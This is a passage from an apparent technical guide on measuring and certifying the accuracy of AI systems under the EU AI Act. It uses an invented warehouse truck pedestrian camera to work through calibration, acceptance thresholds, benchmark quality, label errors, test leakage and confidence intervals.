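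A threshold of 10% makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten cases with a score of 10% is positive. The AUC does not measure calibration. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold. A calibration plot shows the problem by comparing the estimated probabilities with the observed frequencies. The expected calibration error groups the cases into bins by score and averages the gaps between the mean score and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If the invented camera gave 1,000 detections a score of about 0.9 and only 700 of them were people, the gap in that bin would be 20 percentage points.

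Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, the distribution of scores for positive and negative cases, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives times t / (1 − t), all divided by the number of cases, where t is the predicted probability at or above which a case is treated. An assessor can use it to compare a system with treating everyone and treating no one.

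### Misses and false alarms in detectors

A detector like the truck camera has to find people anywhere in an image. There is no natural way to count the places where a pedestrian is absent, so true negatives can't be counted and specificity can't be calculated. Developers instead plot the miss rate against the number of false alarms per image or per hour. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some non-medical uses, so their objection to precision-recall curves is weaker here.

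The invented test set cannot show false alarms in empty scenes, because all 10,000 of its images contain a pedestrian. The provider also needs footage of empty aisles, with pallets, posters and reflections that the camera could mistake for people. Suppose that such footage gives these results:

| Operating threshold | Weighted miss rate | False stops per eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5% | 12 |
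| Current | 2.5% | 2 |
| High | 4.5% | 0.3 |

The provider needs a limit on false stops as well as the 3% limit on misses. The low setting looks safest if only misses are limited, but it produces 12 false stops per shift, and a driver may well respond by switching the camera off, after which it detects no one. To set the second limit, the provider needs some knowledge of how drivers behave.

The counts also depend on what counts as a correct detection. The detector draws a box around each person, and the evaluator compares it with a box drawn by a human. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector's box is the right size but shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, the result is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. If it is shifted by half its width, the result is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. Under a common rule that requires at least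 0.5, the second box counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although the truck would still have stopped. The draft standard prEN 18281, CEN-CENELEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), stresses that evaluators should outline how they match boxes before they calculate F1.

The draft also covers average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve and is useful for comparing detectors during development. But average precision covers the whole range of thresholds and the truck uses only one, so a detector with better average precision can still miss more people at the truck's threshold.

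### Representative data and results by group

A metric's value also depends on who and what is in the test set. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps chosen proportions, such as those of men and women, the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that doing this for several properties at once takes a very large data set. Developers therefore tend to preserve the proportions of each property separately, but not those of their combinations. The test set may then have enough women and enough Black patients but hardly any Black women, and nobody would notice if the system performed poorly for them.

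Averages can also hide such differences in the invented camera. Suppose that 450 of the 9,000 images from lit aisles show people shorter than 1.60 metres, and that these images account for 47 of the 90 misses. The miss rate is then 10.4% for shorter people and 0.5% for everyone else, although the cell's average is only 1%. Differences between groups are also a known concern in police face recognition.

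The equipment used in a test can affect the score as much as the people in it. *Clinical and technical evidence*, from NICE, which assesses health technology for England's health service, describes a study of melanoma software with three cameras. With the threshold set so that the software missed no melanomas, its precision was 17.9% with an iPhone 6s, 13.4% with a Galaxy S6 and 9.5% with a digital SLR camera. Clinicians' precision was 20.3%. Of the study's 514 participants, 96.8% were white, which leaves about 16 others, far too few to establish how well the software works for them.

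A provider can't always equalize every metric across groups. If melanoma is common in one group and rare in another, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity in both will have much lower precision in the second, as in the prevalence table. Moving the operating threshold for one group can bring the precisions closer, but then the sensitivities differ. Someone has to decide which difference matters more and record the reason.

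TS 4213 has some of the most concrete rules on test data. It sets out a five-step process: determine the task, specify the metrics, run the evaluation, collect and analyse the outputs, and generate the results. Three of its rules are mandatory:

- Anyone comparing models must test them all on the same data.
- The test data must not overlap with the training data.
- Developers must not use information from the test set to adjust a model's settings, because this makes the results too optimistic.

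TS 4213 recommends, but does not require, that test data represent the intended use and that no person appear in both training and test data, even in different recordings. Its example is a model meant to distinguish native from non-native Spanish speakers. If a speaker is in the training data, the model can recognize the voice and give the right answer without having learned anything about accents. To follow this recommendation, developers of the truck camera would have to keep each warehouse worker in only one of the two sets. TS 4213 also notes that cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one data set into training and test parts, does not measure the final model's performance, since developers usually retrain the model on all the data afterwards. If the file contains only a cross-validation score, the assessor therefore has no measurement of the actual product.

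TS 4213 warns against relying on accuracy alone when classes are unbalanced, but it makes the choice of metric depend on the use case and sets no pass mark. It covers only classification, so developers of detectors also need prEN 18281. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO/IEC registered a draft of its planned replacement on 29 May 2026. The draft's title, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, indicates a wider scope.

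### Justifying an acceptance threshold

Providers often compare their system with people who do the same task. DermaSensor's study set a goal of 90% sensitivity, based on published results for dermatologists, and also compared the device with the participating primary care doctors, who reached 83.0%. A device with 86% sensitivity would have beaten the doctors but missed the dermatologist-based goal. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do better than dermatologists, while lower performance may be enough for software that adds to a general practitioner's visit.

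A goal for sensitivity alone also sets no limit on false alarms, so a device that flagged every lesion would meet it. Van Calster and colleagues find no decision-analytic basis for demands such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the number of false alarms that result depends on specificity and prevalence. DermaSensor also reports an AUC of 0.803 for the device and 0.726 for the doctors, which suggests that the device ranked lesions better and did not just flag more of them. However, doctors had found every lesion in the study suspicious enough to biopsy, so the device's specificity for ordinary moles could be quite different.

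Comparing a new device with an existing one, as in the FDA's 510(k) route, avoids the question of which human to compare it with. But if each new device is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, the fifth successor can be five points worse than the original. A new kind of product may also have no existing device to compare with.

A risk budget derives the acceptance threshold from the harm that people will tolerate. Suppose the provider of the invented camera accepts at most 3 serious injuries per 100,000 truck-years. Suppose also that a situation in which only the camera can prevent an injury occurs once per 1,000 truck-years, or 100 times per 100,000 truck-years. The camera may then fail in at most 3 of those 100 situations, which gives the limit of 3%.

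This is the most transparent justification, but it needs numbers that are hard to get. If critical situations are twice as common as the provider thinks, the limit drops to 1.5% and the camera no longer meets it. Critical situations may also be concentrated in difficult places. If half of them happen in the yard and a quarter each in the aisles and docks, the relevant miss rate is 0.25 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%, instead of 2.5%. The operational profile describes where the camera encounters pedestrians, but a risk budget depends on where those pedestrians are in danger. Missing a pedestrian in one image also does not necessarily mean the truck will fail to stop, because the camera takes many images as the truck approaches. Finally, the calculation cannot show that 3 injuries are acceptable.

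Providers can also justify a threshold by comparison with the state of the art, which helps rule out systems that are clearly worse than others. But published scores usually come from different test sets, with different prevalence and different rules for counting errors, so the comparison may mean little. The best available system can also be too poor for the job. If every pedestrian camera on the market missed 12% of people in a dark yard, that would be a reason to keep trucks out of the yard at night.

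The accuracy requirement exists to limit harm, so deriving the threshold from a risk budget seems best where the data allow it, with the other comparisons used as checks. It also helps to fix the threshold before the final test, because a provider who knows that the camera scored 2.5% can easily find reasons for a limit of 3%.

### What the standards leave to providers

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict that the harmonised standards will prescribe procedures and leave the value judgments to providers and, ultimately, to the enforcement authorities. They expect this because standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of values and because there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

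CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, *Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), has almost the same sentence, so the omission is probably deliberate and a later version is unlikely to fill it. The draft prEN 18281 likewise says that the choice and weighting of metrics should reflect the context of use and the consequences of errors, but it does not fix the weights.

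But providers would not have a free choice of criteria. prEN 18228 has sections on a management policy for setting the criteria, a process for establishing and updating them, and separate criteria for the overall remaining risk. An assessor could reject a file that states the 3% limit without explaining how it was chosen. The text may still change, since DIN's public enquiry in Germany closed only on 11 November 2026.

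Numerical requirements are easier to set for a single type of product, where regulators know the task and the likely harm. The FDA's special controls are one way to set them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific European standards will include such requirements. The draft of Part 4 of prEN 18229, which covers accuracy, will be the most direct test of their prediction when it appears.

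## Selecting a benchmark and judging its quality

A 3% limit on the invented camera's weighted miss rate means little until someone chooses the test images, and the AI Act leaves that choice to the provider as well. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, expects future standards to set criteria for choosing benchmarks, as well as metrics and thresholds. The harmonised standard on accuracy is not finished, so for now the assessor has to judge the provider's choice without agreed criteria. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist in which providers who have no recognised benchmark explain how they justify their own, for instance by comparison with the academic literature.

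An assessor can work through seven questions:

1. Does the task match the intended use?
2. Do the cases cover the ODD?
3. Are the labels right?
4. Could the developers have trained or tuned the system on the cases?
5. Is there room left to distinguish systems?
6. Can someone else reproduce the score?
7. Who maintains the test set?

The order saves work. If a benchmark's task has little to do with the product, there is no point in checking its labels.

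### Where the test cases come from

The provider has four main options.

| Option | Cost | Independence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Low, because images and labels already exist | Outsiders chose the cases, but the provider can train on them and usually runs the test | Often low for a specific product |
| Sequestered test by an independent body | High to set up, low for each further product | High | High if the cases resemble the product's use |
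| Test set built for the product | High, for filming and labelling | Depends on who collects and keeps it | High |
| Provider's own data | Low, because the provider already has them | Low | High for existing customers, uncertain for new ones |

In a sequestered test, an independent body keeps the cases secret and runs the provider's software on them. NIST, the US metrology institute, does this for face recognition and related software. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) describes a continuing test of programs that judge the quality of face photos, which developers can enter every four months. The programs did worse on photos from kiosks, where pose and lighting vary, than on a set of better entry photos, so even an independent result applies only to the kind of image tested. A provider can also use a sequestered test only if some body already runs one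 for its kind of product.

Building a test set may cost less than expected. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) reports how long it took to relabel the pedestrians in KITTI, a public set of street images for automated-driving research. In the most careful procedure, annotators spent a total of 104 seconds drawing each box and 125 seconds checking its contents. At that rate, labeling 10,000 pedestrians would take about 635 hours, or four months of full-time work for one person, excluding filming. Drawing each box once and asking 11 people whether it showed a pedestrian took 82 seconds, but the researchers warn that low-quality checks can introduce more errors than they fix.

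The provider's own data are inexpensive and come from a relevant setting, but they have two weaknesses. One is the provider's interest in the result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system's operator often has the most complete records of its use, so a good evaluation may be impossible without the operator's help. The paper doesn't reject evaluations done with that help, but it asks for openness about data access, definitions and assumptions, and for independent replication where feasible.

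The other weakness is that data collected for one purpose may not suit another. If the hypothetical camera's log stores an image only when the camera detects someone, it contains no misses. To measure misses, the provider would have to record continuously and have people search the footage.

A self-assessment is not independent, even when it is structured. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) applied a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to software that recognises emotions in faces. The catalogue helped structure the evaluation, but it is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not count as the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires.

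For the invented camera, the best choice is probably a test set built for the product, with a test laboratory keeping the images and labels. A public benchmark can be a cheap additional check.

### Task and intended use

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim based on it. The term comes from psychology, where researchers measure things like personality that they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks for language models and lists several types of validity. The last column of the table adds possible checks for the invented camera.

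| Type | What it concerns | Possible check for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the test looks plausible | Truck drivers look through the images |
| Content | Whether the cases represent all important aspects of the task | Some people crouch, carry boxes or stand half behind a pallet |
| Ecological | Whether the test resembles real use | The images come from a moving truck |
| Predictive | Whether scores forecast later performance | Trucks whose cameras scored better fail to stop less often |
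| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Cameras rank similarly in a track test with dummies |
| Discriminant | Whether scores differ from tests of other abilities | The ranking does not simply follow image sharpness |

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. When two experts read the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The overall result is still hard to dismiss, because nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

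Detecting a pedestrian is much easier to define than "reasoning", so a camera maker starts from a better position. But the claim in the certification file is that the camera detects people early enough for the truck to stop, and a benchmark of single photographs measures only whether it detects them in each image. A camera that detects a person in nine images out of ten and one that detects the same person only in the last image before impact could get similar scores if the test set has few long-range images. The provider has to explain how detecting people in photographs relates to stopping in time, or test that relationship.

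Evaluators can also measure validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks for abilities behind the correlations between benchmark scores. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and these scores should correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. This method requires scores from many systems on several benchmarks, which a single certification file will rarely contain.

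### Coverage of the operating conditions

Counting a benchmark's cases in each of the product's test cells requires knowing the conditions in each case, and this information is often missing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025), a Joint Research Centre review of about 100 critical studies, reports that it is often hard to find out who produced a benchmark's data, when and how. If nobody recorded the light level or the weather, someone has to estimate them from the images.

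Many benchmark developers also use whatever data are easy to get. In the review by Bean and colleagues, at least 27% of the benchmarks relied on such convenience samples for some or all of their data. Their example is a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles larger ones. The invented camera's test set has the same flaw, because 90% of its images come from lit aisles.

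### Label errors

A label is the answer that the scoring rule treats as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates how often labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged cases where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label, and five people then reviewed each flagged case, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, with rates ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10% for QuickDraw (sketches).

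For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, they found 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation images, or about 6%. This was a minimum, because reviewers checked only the images that the algorithm had flagged. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. With the new labels, the accuracy (in the statistical sense) of conventional image classifiers rose by up to 1.2 percentage points, while that of large multimodal language models rose by 5 to 6. Comparisons on the old labels therefore put the language models at a disadvantage.

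In object detection datasets, the most common annotation error is a missing label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four well-known image sets and found that the original annotators had mainly overlooked small, partly hidden or crowded objects. Detectors' scores changed with the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

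Missing labels can make a detector look safer than it is, because people and detectors tend to overlook the same objects. Suppose the annotators overlooked 20 people in the dark background of the invented camera's 200 images of the yard, and the camera misses 15 of them. The yard's miss rate is then 39 out of 220, or 17.7%, instead of 12%. The weighted miss rate rises from 2.5% to 3.1%, and the camera no longer meets its 3% limit.

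Providers naturally check the labels of the cases their system got wrong. If they check only those, every correction improves the score, because they never look for people whom both the annotators and the camera missed. It is fairer to have someone who can't see the camera's output relabel a random sample from each test cell.

### Leaked test cases and repeated tuning

Contamination means that test cases, or close copies of them, are in the training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that images from every benchmark it examined had leaked into large training collections. This matters even to a small camera maker, since most developers start from a model that someone else trained on images from the internet.

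The clearest evidence of leaked test data comes from language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model that answered a test question and then wrote out the next four questions of the same test set in order, including a typing error. The researchers propose a score that counts every leaked case they detect as wrong. That is reasonable for comparing language models but too harsh for a product that must meet a tight error limit. If 200 of the hypothetical camera's 10,000 test images had leaked, counting them all as misses could raise its overall miss rate by as much as two percentage points, so it would be better to replace them.

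Contamination can also be indirect. In pathology, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that benchmarks shared patients' cases with the training data and, even more often, the institutions those cases came from. A model can learn the look of one hospital's slides, which inflates its score. Similarly, a camera's model might learn the background of a particular warehouse, so its developers should keep whole sites out of the training data, not just individual images.

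Automatic checks for contamination can flag images that are not duplicates. Xu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched a training collection for close matches to the images in a medical benchmark. The search found matches for 19.8% of the benchmark images with one image-comparison model and 4.2% with another. Xu inspected the 20 images flagged under the strictest rule and found at most one possible duplicate. Nearly all the matches were the same kind of scan of a different patient. So a provider's records of where its training images came from are at least as useful as a similarity score.

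Developers can also adapt a system to a test set without training on it. Suppose the camera's developers try 20 versions on the 200 yard images, and each version has a true miss rate of 12%. Each would be expected to miss 24 people, but if the results are independent, the best will typically miss only about 16 by chance. If the developers report that version, the yard's miss rate will appear to be 8% and the weighted rate 2.1%. The effect is smaller in practice because the versions resemble each other. To prevent this kind of adaptation, ISO/IEC TS 4213 forbids using the test set to adjust a model's settings.

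By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets for nearly ten years. To see how much this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They used the same sources and labelling instructions as the original makers. Statistical accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They considered three possible causes:

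- the adaptivity gap, the part of the old score that came from tuning to the old test images;
- the distribution gap, a systematic difference between the old and new images;
- random sampling error, which with 10,000 new ImageNet images was about one percentage point either way.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new ImageNet images than older models did. If tuning to the old test set had been the main cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, because their developers had built on years of results from that set. Each percentage point of improvement on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its old level.

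In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that much of that extra difficulty came from the replication itself. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of crowd workers who agreed with the label, but had asked only about ten workers per image. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing many fair coins ten times each. A few will land heads every time and look two-headed, though more tosses would show that they are fair. Some doubtful new images had likewise received high agreement by luck. After correcting for this, they could not explain 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

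For certification, the ranking of models matters less than the level of their scores. A careful team followed the original recipe and still got scores more than ten points lower, largely because of a subtle flaw in how it selected images. The invented camera is only half a percentage point below its limit, so a small difference in image selection could decide whether it passes. The finding that tuning did little harm is also limited reassurance, because it concerns research models from many groups, and a single provider that needs to pass one particular test has a much stronger reason to tune to it.

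### Room to distinguish systems

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation is mainly a problem for comparing systems. An assessor wants to know whether a product meets its limit, regardless of how many competitors also meet it. But a saturated benchmark may contain only easy cases, and once the remaining errors are about as rare as wrong labels, the score no longer measures the system.

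A common remedy is to build a harder test set from cases that current models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, notes that a model is also marked wrong when the label is wrong, so this method collects label errors. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and used the new labels from Volkov and colleagues to check the images that all 66 got wrong. The label was wrong for 61% of these, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object for which no model named anything in the picture, which is the kind of image that makers of a hard test set want.

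About a fifth of the wrongly labelled images caused every classifier to fail, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones did. Correctly labelled images are therefore a minority of the images on which every classifier failed, although they are eight times as common overall.

Published benchmarks vary in how many of their labels are wrong. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images that come from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. In ImageNet-A, Guo estimates the share of wrong labels at 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself. People picked out clear images for ImageNet-A after it was screened for images that models misclassified, which may have helped. A provider who collects a camera's past misses into a "difficult cases" set is also selecting images by model error, and someone should relabel that set before anyone reports a score on it.

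### Reproducible scoring and maintenance

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) audited 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria. Each criterion was worth up to 15 points, with 10 for meeting it partially. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes the code for running the test. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to replicate their published results, and 4 more had scripts for only part of them. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty. In the later and larger review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

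Popularity is a poor guide to a benchmark's quality. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that language-model developers often quote, had the lowest overall score in the audit, 5.5. A high score does not prove that a benchmark is suitable either, because Reuel and colleagues gave every criterion the same weight and left construct validity to specialists in each field. A benchmark could therefore score well for having tidy code and a contact address, even if it is irrelevant to a system used in warehouses.

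An assessor can test reproducibility by asking for the camera's stored outputs, the labels and the scoring program, and recalculating the miss rate. Small choices in the scoring rule can change that rate. For example, a detector's box with an intersection over union of 0.33 counts as a miss if the rule requires 0.5 and as a detection if it requires 0.3.

Someone also has to correct errors, replace leaked cases and retire the test set when it no longer fits. Even famous benchmarks are often poorly maintained. Volkov and colleagues note that most researchers still use ImageNet's 2012 labels, despite several published corrections. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark for chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, has stricter rules. Anyone who publishes a result must give the version number and declare results from retired versions obsolete, and must not advertise a result for a system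 whose settings differ from those tested.

A provider that maintains its own test set needs similar rules, because Article 15 covers the product's whole lifecycle. If the camera maker adds images of a new type of loading dock, the old and new scores are no longer comparable. Running the previous version of the camera on the new set shows whether a change in the score comes from the camera or from the images.

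### The case for and against public benchmarks

Public benchmarks let anyone compare systems on the same cases and look for mistakes in the benchmark itself. Researchers found the label errors in ImageNet and KITTI because they could download the images. A provider's private test set may have just as many errors, but nobody outside the company can check it.

The main argument against public benchmarks is that developers can tune their systems to the test. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) adds that many benchmarks have commercial roots and that competition can make the score more important than the insight it was meant to give. The results of Recht and colleagues weaken the argument about tuning when a benchmark is used to rank research models, but they do not help a provider who must show an absolute miss rate in a particular warehouse.

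Keeping test cases secret makes it harder for developers to tune their systems to them, but also harder for outsiders to criticise the test. One compromise is to publish some of the cases and keep the rest sealed. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, notes that AILuminate mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming. For the invented camera, the laboratory could publish its labelling instructions and a few hundred images, so that others can judge the quality of the set without being able to train on most of it.

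### Applying the questions to KITTI

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical camera submits a good score on KITTI's pedestrian class. The task is relevant, since the detector has to draw boxes around people in images from a moving vehicle. But the score may not show whether the detector can find a driver crouching beside a wheel, for whom the truck also has to stop. KITTI has a separate class for people who are sitting, and in their relabelling Penquitt and colleagues counted people as pedestrians only if they were standing, walking or running.

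KITTI does far worse on coverage. Its images show streets and roads in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, in daylight, so none of them fall in the truck's three test cells (lit aisles, loading docks, and the yard at night or in rain). An assessor could stop here, but the remaining questions still matter to a developer who wants to use KITTI to choose between detectors.

In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Their 2026 study covered all of KITTI's main object types and raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of the added objects are tiny or lie in regions that KITTI's makers had marked as "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, missing labels came to only 2.4% of the original number, and badly placed boxes to 5.5%. These lower figures are more relevant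 because the truck's ODD starts at 50 pixels, though the figures for pedestrians alone may differ.

KITTI's 7,481 training images and their labels have been public for more than a decade, so a developer should assume that any ready-made detector may have been trained on them. The organisers have never released the labels of the test images, which gives some protection but also leads many researchers to split the training images themselves. In 2025, for example, Penquitt and colleagues set aside 1,497 of them, with 896 labelled pedestrians. Two "KITTI scores" can therefore be based on different images, and now also on different labels, because a separate research group has produced corrections. With label errors of several percent, a one-point lead is little evidence that one detector is better than another.

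The camera's developers could reasonably use KITTI to choose a detector to start from, but they cannot use it to show that the finished camera misses fewer than 3% of the people around a warehouse truck.

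## How many test cases are needed and how certain a score is

The invented camera has a weighted miss rate of 2.5% on its own test set, below the 3% limit. But if the developers had photographed another 10,000 pedestrians in the same places, the camera would have missed a slightly different number. Statisticians call this chance variation sampling error, and an assessor has to allow for it when comparing a score with a limit.

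### The confidence interval

Suppose the camera misses each pedestrian with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of misses in n images then follows the binomial distribution, and the observed miss rate typically differs from the true one by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate. The camera missed 138 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 1.38%, so the standard error is 0.117 percentage points and the interval runs from about 1.15% to 1.61%. If the developers repeated the test many times with new pedestrians, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pedestrians.

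The formula is unreliable when there are few misses. With none, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the camera's miss rate is certain to be zero. Exact binomial intervals avoid this problem.

When errors are rare, the precision of a measured error rate depends mainly on how many errors the test produces. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), a standard for testing systems that recognise faces or fingerprints, gives a "Rule of 30", under which an error rate based on 30 errors is accurate to within about 30%, at 90% confidence. Accuracy to within 10% requires at least 260 errors. The invented camera had only 24 misses in 200 yard images, so its developers would need roughly 2,200 images from the yard to measure its miss rate there to within 10%.

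A score can also be based on far fewer cases than the study includes. DermaSensor tested its device on 1,579 skin lesions, but the device's sensitivity of 95.5% comes from only the 224 that were malignant. The confidence interval is about 92% to 98%, so the whole interval is above the study's goal of 90%.

### The interval for a weighted rate

The weighted miss rate needs a different formula because each test cell has its own miss rate, number of images and share in use. If w is a cell's share in use, the variance (the square of the standard error) is the sum over all cells of

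w² × p × (1 − p) / n

| Test cell | w | p | n | Contribution (millionths) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit aisles | 0.70 | 1% | 9,000 | 0.54 | 7% |
| Loading docks | 0.20 | 3% | 800 | 1.46 | 20% |
| Yard at night or in rain | 0.10 | 12% | 200 | 5.28 | 73% |

The total is 7.27 millionths, which gives a standard error of 0.27 percentage points and an interval of about 1.97% to 3.03%. The upper end is just above the 3% limit. An assessor who only wants to know whether the rate is below 3% could instead calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound, which uses 1.645 standard errors and comes to 2.94%. Whether the camera passes therefore depends on which method is used, so the provider and assessor should agree on the method before the test.

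The yard accounts for 73% of the variance, so more images would help most there. If the miss rates stayed the same, another 200 images from the yard would lower the upper end of the interval to 2.92%, while another 9,000 from the lit aisles would lower it only to 3.02%. With the original total of 10,000 images, the developers could narrow the interval to 2.23% to 2.77%, about half its original width, by taking about 5,100 in the aisles, 2,500 in the docks and 2,400 in the yard. This division makes each cell's number of images proportional to w × √(p × (1 − p)), so the developers need a rough idea of the miss rates beforehand, perhaps from a pilot test.

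These intervals treat the shares in use as exact. If they are rough estimates, the real uncertainty is larger.

### Tests with no failures, or only a few

For very low failure rates, a provider may plan a test that the system should pass without any failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

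(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a system passes all n test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Engineers call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 cases without a failure. It takes about 4,740 cases if the test plan allows one failure, and about 6,300 if it allows two. Statistical certificates that a system behaves stably under small changes to its input use similar bounds.

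The provider has to set the number of allowed failures before testing starts. Suppose a provider runs 2,995 cases, sees one failure, and then continues to 4,740, hoping to see no more. The provider has had two chances to pass, and a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A good system can also easily fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure. The test's power, which is the chance that a good enough system passes, depends on how far the system's failure rate is below the limit. If the developers of the invented camera sampled pedestrians in the proportions found in use, a camera with a true miss rate of 2.5% would need about 6,800 of them for an 80% chance of showing that its miss rate is below 3%, while a camera with a true rate of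 1.5% would need only about 650. Improving a borderline camera may therefore be cheaper than proving that it is good enough.

### Images, patients and runs that are not independent

All these calculations assume independent cases, but video frames are not independent. If a camera records 30 frames a second and a worker stays in view for five seconds, the developers get 150 nearly identical pictures. Ten thousand such frames show only about 67 encounters.

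The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. For groups of m cases each, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are always the same. With ρ = 0.9, the 10,000 frames are worth about 74 independent cases.

Even a small within-group correlation ρ matters when the groups are large. Patients at one hospital share its scanners, staff and referral practices, so their results tend to be correlated. If a study has 500 patients from each of two hospitals and ρ is only 0.02, its 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 91 independent patients. A study at a single hospital can't estimate how much results vary between hospitals.

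ISO/IEC gives a formula for tests in which n people each make m attempts. If aᵢ is the number of errors for person i, and p is now the observed error rate, the variance is

(Σaᵢ² / (m² × n) − p²) / (n − 1)

Suppose the camera's 200 yard images show 20 workers, ten times each. The camera misses one worker eight times, another six times, a third four times and six others once each, for 24 misses in total. The squares of these counts sum to 64 + 36 + 16 + 6 = 122, which gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points for the yard's miss rate, against 2.3 if the images were independent. The 200 images therefore give only as much precision as about 43 independent ones. Even if the aisle and dock images are not clustered, the interval for the weighted miss rate widens to between 1.5% and 3.5%, and the one-sided bound rises to about 3.35%. The camera's miss rate is still 2.5%, but it now fails under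 both conventions.

More images of the same 20 workers would help little. ISO/IEC warns that ten attempts by each of 100 people do not give the same certainty as one attempt by each of 1,000. But finding people is expensive, so several attempts by fewer people often give a more precise result for the same money. The standard requires testers to estimate the uncertainty of their results but makes reporting it optional, so an assessor may have to ask for it.

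A camera's software normally gives the same output for the same image, so running it ten times on that image adds no information. A language model's answers vary, so repeated runs show how consistent it is on each question, but they don't show how it would do on other questions.

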